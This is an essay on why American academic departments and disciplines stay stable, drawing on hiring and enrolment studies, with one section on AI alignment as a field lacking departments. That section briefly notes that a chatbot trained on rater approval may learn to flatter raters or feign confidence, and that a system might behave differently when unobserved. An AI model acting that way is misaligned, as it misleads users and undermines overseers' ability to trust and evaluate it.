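# Academic departments as the stabilizer of disciplines, and AI alignment's lack of them

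## What a discipline is, and where alignment research is done

American universities divide most of their teaching and research among departments, each covering one field, such as history, physics or sociology. The list of arts and sciences departments has changed little in a century, with computer science the largest addition. A student from 1920 would recognize most of the names in a current course catalogue but understand little of what the courses teach. Physicists in 1920 did not yet have quantum mechanics in its modern form, and biologists did not know what genes were made of. Universities have since split and merged their biology departments several times, but physics has kept the same name.

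The list of departments does change over longer periods. American colleges of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries taught mainly Greek, Latin, theology, medicine and law, according to *The resilience of university departments in the United States* (2021). Its researchers, Cantwell, Grossmann and Lucas, also counted professors by department at present-day research universities to test the common belief that universities are running down the humanities to follow grant money into the sciences. They found that department sizes change slowly and don't fit that belief. Even dramatic cuts can be milder than they look. The University of Tulsa announced in 2019 that it would close dozens of programmes, targeting the humanities and social sciences, but it dismissed no tenured professor. A writer in Harvard Magazine complained that Harvard finds it easier to help develop a COVID-19 vaccine than to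 change its own departmental structure. This stability needs explaining, because the knowledge that departments teach keeps changing.

### Disciplines, departments and the fields between them

In *In Defense of Disciplines*, the sociologist Jacobs (2014) defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with degree-granting departments in a large number of colleges and universities. He treats disciplines as the link between undergraduate majors, graduate programmes, departments and the academic job market, a link that takes much the same shape at every American university. His definition is narrower than the everyday sense of a discipline as any branch of knowledge, which is too loose to explain much about universities because most branches of knowledge have no department anywhere.

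In sociology, for example, 1,039 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in 2009 and 112 offered a PhD, by Jacobs's count. Most colleges have a sociology department, which hires the professors, teaches the courses and awards the degrees in that field. An undergraduate who chooses sociology as her major, the subject in which an American bachelor's student specializes, takes a large part of her courses from that department and the rest elsewhere. If she goes on to a PhD and wants an academic career, she looks for a tenure-track post, a probationary professorship that the university either makes permanent (tenure) or ends after a review at about six years. The department's professors choose whom to hire, but, as Cantwell and colleagues note, administrators decide which departments may hire at all. Since a tenured professor may stay for thirty years, departments constantly ask for new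 posts and resist giving up old ones when somebody retires.

Demography, the statistical study of populations, has a scholarly association, respected journals and regular conferences, like a discipline. But Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it and only a handful of doctoral programmes. He also counted no stand-alone demography departments, though the University of California, Berkeley, had one. A young demographer therefore usually applies for jobs in sociology, or sometimes in economics, anthropology or public health, and may well end up at the Census Bureau. Demography is an interdisciplinary field, meaning that it draws on several disciplines and does not control its own hiring. Jacobs complains that the word "interdisciplinary" is slippery, but control over hiring is the part of this definition that matters for whether a field lasts in a university.

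Much interdisciplinary work happens in research centres, which are university units built around a topic. Centres are convenient for receiving outside grants, but they usually can't grant degrees or tenure. Large universities often have more centres than departments, and most professors who work in centres hold their posts in a department.

Money and researchers are not enough to make such a field a discipline. Jacobs gives the example of translational science, which turns basic biomedical findings into treatments. When he wrote, it had its own journals and societies, and the University of Pennsylvania was opening an institute for it with more than eight hundred investigators in a new $370 million complex. Jacobs did not count it as a discipline because it had no departments, PhD programmes or undergraduate degrees.

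Under Jacobs's definition, physics is a discipline but astronomy, among the oldest of the sciences, is a doubtful case, as he points out himself. More than 850 institutions offered physics degrees in 2009, against 87 for astronomy and another 32 for astrophysics. Jacobs chose astronomy to show that intellectual standing is not enough to make a field a discipline. Björn Hammarfelt, who wrote the article on disciplines in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization, objects that nobody can say how many universities are enough. He also asks whether classical languages would stop being a discipline if enough universities gave them up. The objection is fair, since Jacobs's own figures give 288 bachelor's programmes for classics, once the core of a college education, and 1,267 for history, with no clear cutoff between them.

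The sociologist Stephen Turner had earlier offered a definition that doesn't require counting departments. Roughly, a discipline exists where people with degrees in a field hold the posts that award degrees in that field, and where universities exchange the students trained this way. Astronomy probably meets Turner's definition but only partly meets Jacobs's. Translational science, which had no departments, meets neither. Demography falls far short of Jacobs's definition and comes little closer to meeting Turner's, since demographers in universities typically hold posts in departments of other fields.

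### How American universities came to have departments

Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, dates the origin of the system to between 1870 and 1915, when American colleges acquired graduate schools, elective courses and the expectation that professors would hold a doctorate and publish research. Professors also organized nationally by subject. The American Social Science Association, founded in 1865 for amateurs interested in almost any social question, broke up after 1880 as specialists left to form their own associations: scholars of modern languages in 1883, historians in 1884 and economists in 1885. Mathematicians organized in 1888 and sociologists in 1905.

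The same people were also organizing their universities into departments, and by 1900 most of the leading universities were run that way. Departments and national associations supported each other. A historian now belonged both to his university's history department and to a national body of historians who could judge his work, and there was little place in either for amateur scholars.

All this happened while higher education was growing very fast. Menand gives 563 institutions of higher learning in 1870, with 52,000 students and 5,553 professors, and 977 in 1890, with 238,000 students and 15,809 professors. He attributes the new structure to professors specializing and demanding credentials, as doctors and lawyers were doing at the time. Universities were good at supplying both because they control who enters and who leaves with a degree.

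The growth figures also imply that early departments were small. Institutions in 1890 averaged about sixteen professors for the whole curriculum, so a department in a typical college would have had one or two people. Jacobs describes departments before the Second World War as "lonely outposts" and dates disciplines in their present form no earlier than that war. The century of stability therefore describes the list of departments better than the departments themselves. The names and national associations go back to about 1900, while large departments with many specialists in the same field came with the expansion after 1945.

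### Abbott's claim

Menand's account explains how departments began better than why they have lasted, because many professions have been reorganized since 1915. The best-known argument about why departments last is in "The Context of Disciplines", the fifth chapter of *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000) by Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Abbott had earlier written *The System of Professions* (1988), a study of how occupations divide expert work among themselves, and a history of Chicago's sociology department.

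Abbott argues that American disciplines last because they organize both the national market for professors and the departments within each university that teach undergraduate majors. He calls this "dual institutionalization." A university that abolished one of these departments on its own would cut itself off from that discipline's market for professors and lose a subject that students expect to find. A field that controls neither the hiring of professors nor a major stays between departments, or its people and topics return to one of them.

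The other chapters are about ideas, and argue that schools of thought in the social sciences keep splitting over the same few oppositions and rediscovering old positions under new names.

Abbott ties the system to particular American circumstances. *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014), a set of notes on the chapter posted by a member of a university class on interdisciplinarity, describes them. American universities were numerous and decentralized, so no central authority imposed a common internal structure, and the disciplines supplied one. Faculty employment grew faster while the disciplines were forming than it ever has since, which gave the new specialists jobs. The aspiring professions also began to require a degree before professional training. Harvard Medical School, according to Menand, did not require a bachelor's degree until 1900. None of these conditions was inevitable,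 and a country with a ministry that assigned professors to universities might have developed a different system.

Abbott also offers an explanation of how departments stay fixed while knowledge changes. He says the social structure of disciplines is more or less constant but does not determine what they study. Disciplines keep negotiating that with one another, so a department can replace most of its subject matter without having to close. Jacobs similarly says that no authority polices the border between sociology and political science. When economists started to write about the family, sociologists had no authority to complain to. They could borrow from the economists or argue with them, and the departments on both sides carried on.

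The class notes suggest that Abbott may have been too fond of disciplines to be neutral about them, and present the whole history as one of power and self-preservation. Abbott did have an interest in departments, since he was chairing Chicago's sociology department when the book came out. But he can still be right about how they work, and people can check his claim about hiring against records of who got which job.

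### AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. This is difficult because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the system scores well on some measure, and that measure is seldom exactly what the engineers want. A chatbot trained on the approval of human raters, for instance, may learn to flatter them or to sound confident when it does not know the answer. Alignment researchers look for better measures to train on, try to work out from a system's internal workings what it has learned, and test whether a system that behaves well under observation would also do so unobserved. They take most of their tools from machine learning (the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data) and some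 of their questions from philosophy and decision theory. "AI safety" is a broader label that also covers problems such as deliberate misuse. Many surveys and training programmes count people under this label, so their figures are not for alignment alone.

Alignment has no established set of university departments of its own. The companies that build the most capable AI models employ alignment researchers, who can study those models more closely than most outsiders can. Nonprofit organizations, many of which depend on philanthropic grants, do their own research and test the companies' models. Several governments have set up institutes to examine advanced AI systems, and some of the staff there work on alignment. Within universities, alignment research happens mostly in computer science departments, where an alignment researcher is in much the same position as a demographer in a sociology department.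 Her colleagues study other things, and she is hired and teaches as a computer scientist.

On Abbott's account, this is a weak position for a field that hopes to last. His account is about universities, though. He thought that intellectuals without a discipline have trouble succeeding outside them, a claim that the class notes on his chapter dispute. Alignment researchers already have employers outside universities, some of them very rich. It is unclear whether a field can last for decades on company salaries, grants and government posts, with no departments to hire its people and teach its undergraduates, or whether it eventually becomes part of computer science.

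## How departments hire one another's graduates

One half of Abbott's dual institutionalization is the national market for professors, in which departments at one university hire people who trained at another.

A history department, for example, trains a doctoral student for several years but seldom hires her itself, so she applies to history departments at other universities. Nearly every university has one, and the professors there expect applicants to hold a PhD in history. A committee in Ohio can therefore write an advertisement that a graduate in Texas understands, without any agreement between the two universities. When the department that trained her has a vacancy, its professors choose among graduates of other departments in the same way.

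Suppose now that her university merges history into a school of human studies and awards its PhDs under the new name. Little may change on campus, where the same professors teach much the same courses. But the next doctoral students will apply to history departments elsewhere with a degree that no other university awards, and hiring committees will have to work out whether a doctor of human studies is a historian. Many won't bother, because they have plenty of historians to choose from. Abbott concluded that a university could not leave the system without harming the academic prospects of its own PhDs. The change harms the students first, since the professors who voted for it keep their jobs. It harms the department later, when good applicants to its doctoral programme see where its graduates end up and go elsewhere.

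Abbott also blamed labour-market pressure for the lack of diversification among disciplines. The class notes describe this as puzzling, because their writer had always heard that an unusual combination of skills helps a candidate. Both can be true. An unusual specialism can help, since a department with eight historians of America may badly want a historian of medieval Egypt. But an unusual degree title probably doesn't, because the committee has to accept the candidate as a historian before it compares her with the others.

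### An invented example

Suppose a field has 100 departments, each with one vacancy and four new PhDs a year. Departments never hire their own graduates, and they consider only people whose degree carries the field's name. Every year 400 graduates compete for 100 posts, so one in four becomes a professor, and the average department places one of its four graduates in another department.

If one department renames its degree, its four graduates can't get posts in the other 99 departments, where committees look for the old name. They can't stay where they are either, so none of them becomes a professor. The department can still fill its own vacancy from the 396 graduates of the other departments, whose chances of becoming professors rise slightly, from 25 to about 25.3 percent. Only the four people with the new degree are worse off, so nobody elsewhere has a reason to object.

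If ten departments rename their degrees together and hire one another's graduates, they have ten vacancies for 40 graduates, so one in four gets a post, as before. The 90 departments that kept the old name have 90 vacancies for 360 graduates and also place one in four. A group can therefore leave without lowering its average placement rate, while a department that leaves on its own places nobody. Even if many departments would like the change, each has good reason to wait for the others.

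The average is the same even in a market of two departments, where each hires one of the other's four graduates every year. A market that small has a different weakness when vacancies are irregular. If each department has either two vacancies in a year or none, with equal probability and independently of the others, the average is still one a year, but a graduate may find no vacancies at all in the year she finishes.

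| Departments that recognize the degree | Possible employers for each graduate | Average share of graduates who get posts | Years with no vacancy open to a given graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 25% | practically none |
| 10 | 9 | 25% | about 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | all |

A closure also does more damage in a small market. If one of ten departments closes, the graduates of the others lose one of nine possible employers, but if one of two closes, the graduates of the other lose their only one. Hiring committees in small markets also have less choice. A department in the market of 100 chooses among 396 candidates each year, while a department in the market of two chooses among four, and possibly none of them know the period or method it needs taught. The table overstates the advantage of large markets in one respect, because real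 vacancies tend to rise and fall together. In a recession, many universities freeze hiring at once, so having 99 possible employers does not help much.

### How many graduates a field can place

The odds of one in four depend on how many PhDs each professor trains, which differs considerably between real fields. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2014) adapted R0 from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population without immunity. Their R0, the faculty reproduction number, is the average number of PhDs that one professor graduates in a career. They estimated it at 7.8 for engineering in the United States.

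In a field of constant size, about 1/R0 of the PhDs can become professors. If the field has N professors who each serve for T years, N/T of them retire every year. Each professor graduates R0 students over those T years, so the field graduates N × R0/T students a year. Dividing the vacancies by the graduates gives 1/R0. For engineering this is 12.8 percent, or about one in eight. If each department in the invented field above has thirty professors with thirty-year careers, one of them retires every year. Its four graduates a year add up to 120 over thirty years, or four for each professor, so R0 is four.

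Growth raises the share of new PhDs who can become professors, because a growing field has new posts to fill as well as retirements. With thirty-year careers and steady growth of 2 percent a year, the share rises by about a third, to 17 percent for engineering. By Menand's figures, the number of American professors grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1890, and steady growth at that rate would roughly double the share. This helps explain why Abbott gave such weight to fast growth in the decades when the disciplines formed. When departments are all expanding, they can hire one another's graduates, and young specialists have a reason to base a career on the new degree. R0, the number of PhDs a professor graduates over a career, doesn't fall automatically when growth stops, because professors still want doctoral students to help with their research.

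Departments can also differ widely in ways that a single R0 doesn't show. Jacobs counted about nine times as many institutions offering a bachelor's degree in sociology as offering a PhD. The 900 or so without a PhD program hire sociologists trained elsewhere, so each doctoral department can train more people than it needs to replace its own professors. Those 900 departments depend on undergraduate enrolment, so the job market for professors is sensitive to what students choose to study.

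Where R0 is high, most graduates never become professors. An engineer who joins a company probably loses little if her degree has an unfamiliar name, provided she can do the job. Departments should therefore face less pressure to keep the standard name in fields whose graduates mostly go into industry.

### Disciplines as cartels

Stephen Turner, whose definition of a discipline depends on this exchange of graduates, calls disciplines "cartels that organize markets for the production and employment of students", which they do by excluding job-seekers who trained elsewhere. As Jacobs presents the argument, a discipline has an "internal labor market", meaning that its departments typically hire specialists in the field. Without one, nonspecialists can take the posts and the field has less control over its specialized knowledge. Turner thinks that interdisciplinary programmes often fail because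 they have no such market and are exposed to whatever happens around them. He sees a danger that a closed discipline will fossilize, but also an advantage, because people who trained in fundamentally the same way can judge the quality of one another's work.

Jacobs builds on this account, but where Turner starts from a market that already exists, Jacobs asks how a field gets one. Its advocates have to persuade colleges all over the country to set up the same department. Universities tend to copy one another, which helps once a field has some momentum, but few will copy a department that covers only a small subject. Successful fields are therefore broad. Sociology is much broader than demography or gerontology, the study of ageing, and some sociologists, such as experimental social psychologists and comparative historians, have little to say to each other as a result. Jacobs counts fifty subgroups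 in sociology, and he thinks that competition between such groups for students and other resources keeps a discipline moving. If he is right, Turner's worry about fossilization is partly misplaced, since the breadth that a field needs to enter the market also makes it harder for any one school to settle its questions for good.

The other amendment is that a discipline can lose its market. It needs students who choose the subject, deans who approve the posts and colleagues in other fields who respect the work enough to support a candidate for tenure. Physics is well respected, but fewer American institutions offered physics degrees when Jacobs wrote than thirty years earlier, and physicists increasingly share a department with astronomers. Disciplines such as sociology also lack the legal protection of professions such as medicine, which many states forbid people to practise without a licence.

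No law punishes a department for hiring outsiders, which is a problem for the cartel account. In the invented example, a department gains nothing directly by refusing an outsider. It never hires its own graduates, so its vacancy goes to another department's student either way, and the prospects of its own four graduates depend on whom the other departments hire. In an ordinary cartel, a member in this position would be tempted to cheat. A sociology department could hire the best candidate from any field while the other departments kept to the rule and went on hiring its PhDs.

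If departments seldom do this, Turner's remark about judging quality is probably the better explanation. Sociologists can judge a dissertation in sociology much more confidently than one in biophysics. They also need a colleague who can teach the introductory course. If this explanation is right, departments should hire quite freely from fields whose work resembles their own, whatever the name on the degree, and hardly at all from distant ones.

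### What hiring records show

The simplest measure of how closed a discipline is is its own-field hiring rate, the share of a department's professors whose highest degree is in that department's field. In a 2004 national survey of American faculty, the rate was 92.3 percent in sociology, 91.2 percent in economics and 58.3 percent in computer science. Computer science's youth probably explains part of the difference. The first American computer science departments date only from the 1960s, and many of their early professors had trained in mathematics or electrical engineering because there was no computer science degree to take.

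Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore ran a much larger test in *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, using a census of tenure-track professors at PhD-granting American universities from 2011 to 2023. The census recorded the university where each professor earned a doctorate but not the department, so they identified the department from dissertation records, researchers' online profiles and the affiliations on publications. This let them link 107,039 professors' doctoral departments to the departments that hired them, across 12,832 departments and 116 fields. They called a hire interdisciplinary only if the two departments had no field in common, so a computer science PhD hired by a joint department of computer science and biology counted as staying within the field.

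By this definition, 37 percent of the professors had crossed from one field to another. When the 116 fields were grouped into ten broad domains, such as engineering and the humanities, only 17 percent had crossed, so the figure depends heavily on how finely fields are divided. Each field also has an import rate, the share of its professors who trained in other fields, and an export rate, the share of its PhDs with professorships who work in other fields. Subtracting the import rate from 100 percent gives the share of professors who trained in the field where they work, which can be compared with the 2004 survey.

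| Field | Own-field professors, 2004 survey | Own-field professors, 2011–2023 census | Field's PhDs who are professors in other fields | Professors whose own doctoral department hired them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 92.3% | 78% | 30% | 1.9% |
| Economics | 91.2% | 78% | 43% | 2.3% |
| Computer science | 58.3% | 72% | 31% | 6.0% |

The first two columns can't be read as a trend, because the survey and the census use different lists of fields. The census lists criminology separately, for example, so a criminologist in a sociology department counts as an outsider. In the newer data the three disciplines look rather alike, with computer science only slightly more open than the others. Its outsiders often come from neighboring fields, since computer science, computer engineering and electrical engineering train sizeable shares of one another's professors.

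The last column supports the invented example's assumption that graduates depend on other universities for academic jobs. Sociology and economics departments almost never hire their own PhDs, though in nursing 34.9 percent of professors work in the department that trained them. The real market is also more lopsided than the invented one, since 5,397 of the 12,832 departments had not trained a single professor in the data. Renaming a degree would do little harm to such a department's academic placements, because it has none. Departments that train professors for the others have the most to lose, though a very prestigious one might also have the best chance of persuading others to follow it.

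### Whether the markets are separate

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used the import and export rates to test two accounts of academic hiring. In the first, each field is a separate labour market, and people change fields mainly when their own has trained too many. A field with a surplus would export many of its graduates and have little reason to import, so high export rates should go with low import rates. In the second, fields are neighbouring regions in one space of topics, and people move in both directions wherever the topics overlap, so the two rates should rise and fall together.

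They found the second pattern, and it was strong. Across fields, the rank correlation between import and export rates was 0.88, where 1 means that the two rankings agree exactly. Small fields exchanged a larger share of their people with other fields than large ones did, much as a larger share of a small country lies near its border. Information science imported 70 percent of its 849 professors, while computer science imported 28 percent of its 4,642. They measured the distance between fields with a model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point, with similar papers near one another. Hiring between two fields fell by 64 percent for each standard deviation of extra distance between them.

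Using the same model, they found that most professors who moved into another field's department, such as physicists hired by astronomy departments, did not change their research topics. Of all who moved, 42.9 percent had published on the new department's topics before it hired them and continued to do so, and 34.5 percent kept to the topics of their old field. Only 20 percent switched topics around the time of the move.

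This is good evidence that the markets are not sealed, and it fits the judgment explanation better than the cartel explanation. It also weakens the invented example, where committees looked only at the name of the degree. Real committees read the work, at least when it comes from a neighbouring field, and some would hire the historian with the human studies degree.

But the correlation of 0.88 is probably due in part to how the list divides fields. It splits the life sciences into seventeen parts, including cell biology, molecular biology and microbiology, and any subject split this finely will have high import and export rates. Biological sciences imports 69 percent of its professors and exports 64 percent of its PhDs, while the rates for the natural sciences as a whole are 18 and 20 percent. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore acknowledge that no tree of disciplines captures these relations well.

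The other reservation, which matters more for Abbott's argument, is that everyone in the data has a tenure-track job. If a department renamed its degree and none of its graduates ever found an academic post, they would be missing from the data, and no export rate would reveal it. The data can therefore show how people cross between fields but reveal very little about how many tried and failed. Crossing seems to be hard even for those who manage it. They took 7.1 years on average to get from the doctorate to a first tenure-track post, against 5.4 years for those who stayed in their field. The wait was significantly longer in 38 fields and significantly shorter in none. Over their first five years in post, they published 6.3 percent more papers than comparable colleagues. This makes it hard to argue that departments were right to make them wait, although the ones who got through may simply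 have been the strongest candidates.

Something similar happens to people who stay in their discipline but do interdisciplinary doctoral work. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) followed 32,977 people who took up faculty posts between 2005 and 2018, when doctoral research was becoming more interdisciplinary in most fields. Thirteen percent started at a university in the top tenth for their subfield, and candidates with interdisciplinary doctoral work found those places harder to get. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore also cite a finding that Americans with interdisciplinary dissertations earn less in their first year after the PhD than those with single-discipline dissertations.

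Abbott's argument requires only that most of the posts open to a discipline's graduates are in departments of that discipline, not that these job markets are closed. This is still true for the large old disciplines. About 70 percent of sociology PhDs with professorships are in sociology departments. Political science departments hire 82 percent of their professors from political science, and the figures for chemistry, physics and philosophy are 81, 79 and 77 percent. Sociology trained only about 2 percent of all the professors in the census, so only about 2 percent of sociology professors would be sociologists by training if hiring committees ignored the field of the degree. At the other extreme, some fields have departments but trained few of their own professors. International affairs departments hire 96 percent of their professors from other fields, and computational biology departments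 hire 88 percent.

Economics does not fit the picture of neighbouring regions well. It imports only 22 percent of its professors and exports 43 percent of its PhDs, mainly to management, finance, business administration and public policy, which send few people back. The census counts 2,963 economics PhDs with professorships but only 2,139 professors in economics departments, or about 139 such PhDs for every 100 posts. A field that places people in other departments can train more PhDs for the same number of posts at home, so an economics PhD's chance of a professorship at these universities is about 39 percent better than 1/R0.

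### Applied fields

The surplus of economists bears on an older dispute about who trains the professors in applied fields such as business and nursing. In "The Disciplines and the Future", a chapter in a volume edited by Steven Brint, Abbott argued that applied fields still recruit their professors from the disciplines. If so, the disciplines keep control of academic training even when undergraduates leave them for more practical degrees. Brint (2002), whose chapter "The Rise of the 'Practical Arts'" is in the same volume, doubted this and thought that applied fields increasingly train their own professors.

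The import and export rates that Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore give for single fields divide the verdict.

| Applied field | Professors who trained in other fields | Field's PhDs who are professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 14% | 4% |
| Social work | 21% | 10% |
| Criminology | 44% | 27% |
| Accounting | 48% | 20% |
| Finance | 69% | 46% |
| Management | 71% | 68% |
| Public policy | 81% | 78% |

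Brint was right about nursing and social work, which are as closed to outsiders as sociology or economics. Both prepare students for licensed occupations, which may help explain why their departments want professors with the same degree. Finance and public policy look closer to what Abbott had in mind, since they import most of their professors and economics is one of the main sources. Management is harder to place, because a professor of management with a PhD in marketing also counts as an import, and marketing is not a discipline in Abbott's sense. When fields are grouped into domains, some of these hires no longer count as imports. Applied sciences, a domain that includes business, agriculture and architecture, then imports 35 percent of its professors. Education imports 30 percent, and public administration and policy imports 74 percent. These figures describe a single period, so they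 can't show whether applied fields are becoming more self-sufficient, as Brint argued.

### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Abbott tied his explanation to American conditions. The little evidence from elsewhere suggests that professors move between fields in much the same way. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore cite studies of Dutch universities in the 1970s and 1980s, in which about a quarter of physics PhDs took positions outside physics. Physics, chemistry, law and economics sent the most people to other fields. In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's own data, the figure for American physicists is 29 percent, though the Dutch and American studies measured different things.

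Departments may hire one another's graduates for different reasons in different countries. The American system works because no single body decides which subjects exist, so a degree's value depends on whether other departments accept it. In France, a national council with a section for each discipline has for decades had to approve most candidates before a university can appoint them as lecturers. Disciplines can last just as long in this system, partly because they are on the state's list. A French university that created a new doctorate would have to worry less about whether other departments accepted it and more about which section of the council would agree to examine its graduates.

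## How undergraduate teaching pays for departments

A dean has to agree to fund a post before a hiring committee can choose among applicants. In most arts and sciences departments, the case for funding it rests largely on teaching, including courses for the undergraduate major, which is the other half of Abbott's dual institutionalization.

Some students major in a department's subject and need perhaps ten courses in it. Many others need a single course, because their college requires everybody to study some science, some writing or a foreign language. When a professor retires, the chair shows the dean how many students the department teaches and asks to replace her. If the dean agrees, the department advertises for somebody with a PhD in the subject, so its undergraduates in effect pay for another university's graduate to have a job. The new professor teaches the next students, some of whom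 will major in the subject.

Suppose each professor teaches five courses a year with thirty students in each, or 150 places. If a department graduates fifteen majors a year and each takes ten of its courses, they fill 150 places a year, enough to occupy one professor. If the college also requires each of its 1,000 graduates a year to take one course in the department, that fills another 1,000 places, enough for nearly seven more professors. The department would lose far more students if the college dropped the requirement than if it closed the major.

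The major still matters because the college needs specialists to teach the advanced courses for majors, while any competent person, including a lecturer on a one-year contract, could teach the introductory course. The requirement brings in most of the students, but the major is the better reason to hire people who do research in the subject.

A major also lasts because other colleges offer it. Jacobs lists eight fields that were each offered by more than a thousand American institutions in 2009: biology, chemistry, English, history, mathematics, political science, psychology and sociology. A college that dropped history would have to explain why to applicants, who could find it at most of the other colleges on their list, but few applicants would notice the lack of a demography major. Colleges therefore have a reason to keep the common majors through lean years, and each department that survives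 may still hire the discipline's PhDs.

### Physics and astronomy

Jacobs's table for 2009 lists 812 institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in physics (slightly fewer than his text gives) and 119 that offered one in astronomy or astrophysics. The gap is largely due to student numbers rather than intellectual standing. Introductory astronomy is a popular way to meet a science requirement, but a physics department can teach it with one or two astronomers. Few of the students major in astronomy, so most colleges have little reason to create a separate department.

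This affects the job market too. By the same table, 191 universities offered a PhD in physics and 62 in astronomy. Assuming they all offered the bachelor's degree too, 621 institutions offered a bachelor's but no PhD in physics, compared with only 57 in astronomy. Many PhDs find jobs at such institutions, so astronomers have fewer places to apply in their own discipline. They can apply to physics departments, but then physicists decide whether to hire them.

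Physics is less secure than you might expect from its 812 degrees. Jacobs checked the websites of 383 colleges and universities to see whether each field had its own department.

| Field | Schools that taught the field as a degree or in a department | Schools with a separate department |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 80% | 50% |
| Physics | 70% | 45% |
| French | 49% | 8% |
| Anthropology | 47% | 35% |
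| Biochemistry | 38% | 8% |

More than a third of the schools that offered a physics degree had no separate physics department, and these schools tended to be smaller and less elite. Their physicists most often shared a department with astronomers, though some worked alongside engineers. Jacobs attributes the lack of separate departments to the small number of physics majors, since many students in physics courses are only meeting a science requirement. A physicist in a shared department has to convince colleagues from another field that a candidate deserves the job, and may work under a chair who does not know which physicists to ask for a tenure letter.

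Biochemistry is a common major, but it has few departments of its own. In 2010, 463 institutions awarded a bachelor's degree in it, nearly four times as many as in astronomy. Chemistry and biology departments ran many of these degrees, alone or jointly. A major helps a field control its hiring only if the field's own department teaches it.

### Which fields grew

If enrolments justify posts, fields that attract more students should spread to more colleges. Brint, Proctor and colleagues, in *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (2012), tested this against several other explanations. They used the catalogues of 286 four-year colleges and universities from 1980, 1990 and 2000 to count the departments, larger units such as schools of education, and degree-granting interdisciplinary programmes in each of 207 fields. They then ranked the fields by how fast these units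 had grown in number and compared the ranking with changes in student numbers, salaries, research grants and gifts.

The growth of fields correlated most strongly with growth in bachelor's degrees, with a rank correlation of 0.62 over the twenty years. The correlation with salary growth in related occupations was only 0.10, and with National Science Foundation funding it was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance. Gifts of between $100,000 and $1 million had a stronger correlation, 0.57 in the 1990s. For larger gifts it was about half that and not statistically significant, probably because very large gifts go to a few wealthy universities, while a field needs support at many colleges to spread.

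The arts and humanities give the clearest evidence that teaching can sustain fields without grants. Between 1980 and 2000, funding for the two federal endowments for the arts and humanities fell 72 percent after inflation, while the number of arts units in the sample grew 14 percent and humanities units 4 percent.

The match between students and units was loose in some fields, as these examples show.

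| Field | Bachelor's degrees nationally, 1980 | Bachelor's degrees nationally, 2000 | Units in the sample, 1980 | Units in the sample, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information science | 9,965 | 35,713 | 136 | 274 |
| Women's and gender studies | 0 | 763 | 47 | 170 |
| Cognitive sciences | 64 | 862 | 6 | 61 |
| Communications | 18,344 | 46,467 | 210 | 234 |
| Recreation and leisure studies | 5,603 | 17,514 | 75 | 65 |
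| Industrial engineering | 2,975 | 6,056 | 77 | 60 |

Recreation studies tripled its graduates while losing units, presumably because the remaining units grew. Women's studies multiplied its units with very few graduates. Even if the 170 women's studies units in the sample had been the only ones in the country, they would have averaged fewer than five graduates a year each.

The correlation is also weak evidence of which change came first. A student can't major in a subject her college doesn't teach, so opening a new programme produces graduates as well as responding to demand. Brint and colleagues recognize this, though they think it more reasonable to assume that colleges mostly follow students. Their evidence can't settle the question, because they compared one pair of rankings at a time and did not try to separate the influences on each field.

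Abbott's argument is mainly about the older fields, which changed much less. Brint and colleagues found eighteen fields that at least half of the colleges offered in both 1980 and 2000, including physics, history, sociology, English and philosophy. None of the eighteen grew by more than 8 percent, and only physical education shrank by more than that. Student choices therefore seem to have decided which fields joined the old ones, but had much less effect on whether the old ones stayed. The old fields grew little partly because most colleges already taught them. Psychology and sociology gained students much faster than they gained units.

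Hashem (2002), in *Academic Knowledge from Elite Closure to Professional Service*, traced the first institutions to award undergraduate degrees in eight fields that had grown quickly since 1950, including computer science, criminal justice, communication and public administration. These institutions were typically large public universities rather than the most famous ones, and he judged the federal government's role to be crucial. Brint and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectations, selective, wealthy colleges followed student demand at least as closely as others did. The two findings are compatible if large public universities try new majors first and richer colleges then adopt the popular ones.

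### Why departments are slow to shrink

Cantwell and colleagues found that department sizes change slowly, so posts don't simply follow students as majors go in and out of fashion. Their data covered 330 research universities from 2009 to 2018, which included the aftermath of a severe recession. From one year to the next, a department's number of professors most often stayed the same, and the next most common change was a gain or loss of one. Few departments gained or lost more than five.

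In their main models, winning more or larger grants did not lead to more professors either. Publishing more did, but only slightly. A department at the 90th percentile for journal articles could expect about one more professor than one at the 10th percentile, other things being equal.

These data don't include enrolments, so Cantwell and colleagues used national figures from 1997 to 2018 to test whether the number of college teachers in a field rises after the field awards more degrees. Bachelor's degrees had no measurable effect two years later, and more associate degrees, the two-year degrees that community colleges award, were associated with slightly fewer teachers. This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that more enrolments lead directly to more posts.

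There are reasons not to treat this evidence as decisive. Degree counts miss the students who take a single required course, and those students filled most of the classrooms in the example above. The national data also put English, history, philosophy and foreign languages into one category, so a shift of posts from history to English would not show up. Two years is also a short time for a department to change size. The average department in the research university data had about 28 professors. If they serve for thirty years, about one retires each year, and a dean who replaced none of them would need ten years to shrink the department by a third. Enrolments may well influence which retiring professors a dean replaces, but finding out would require records of enrolments and posts in the same departments over several decades.

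Osley-Thomas (2015), in *Are Universities Biased Against the Liberal Arts?*, tracked closures among more than 8,000 departments at 276 universities and colleges between 1975 and 2010. He counted departments that merged or split as surviving, because a merger may reflect a field that is changing rather than declining.

| Group of departments | Departments followed | Closed outright |
|---|---|---|
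| Physical sciences and mathematics | 1,349 | 1.6% |
| Humanities and languages | 2,101 | 3.0% |
| Social sciences | 1,763 | 3.8% |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,408 | 6.3% |
| Education | 865 | 7.5% |
| Business | 796 | 8.8% |
| Health professions | 606 | 13.4% |

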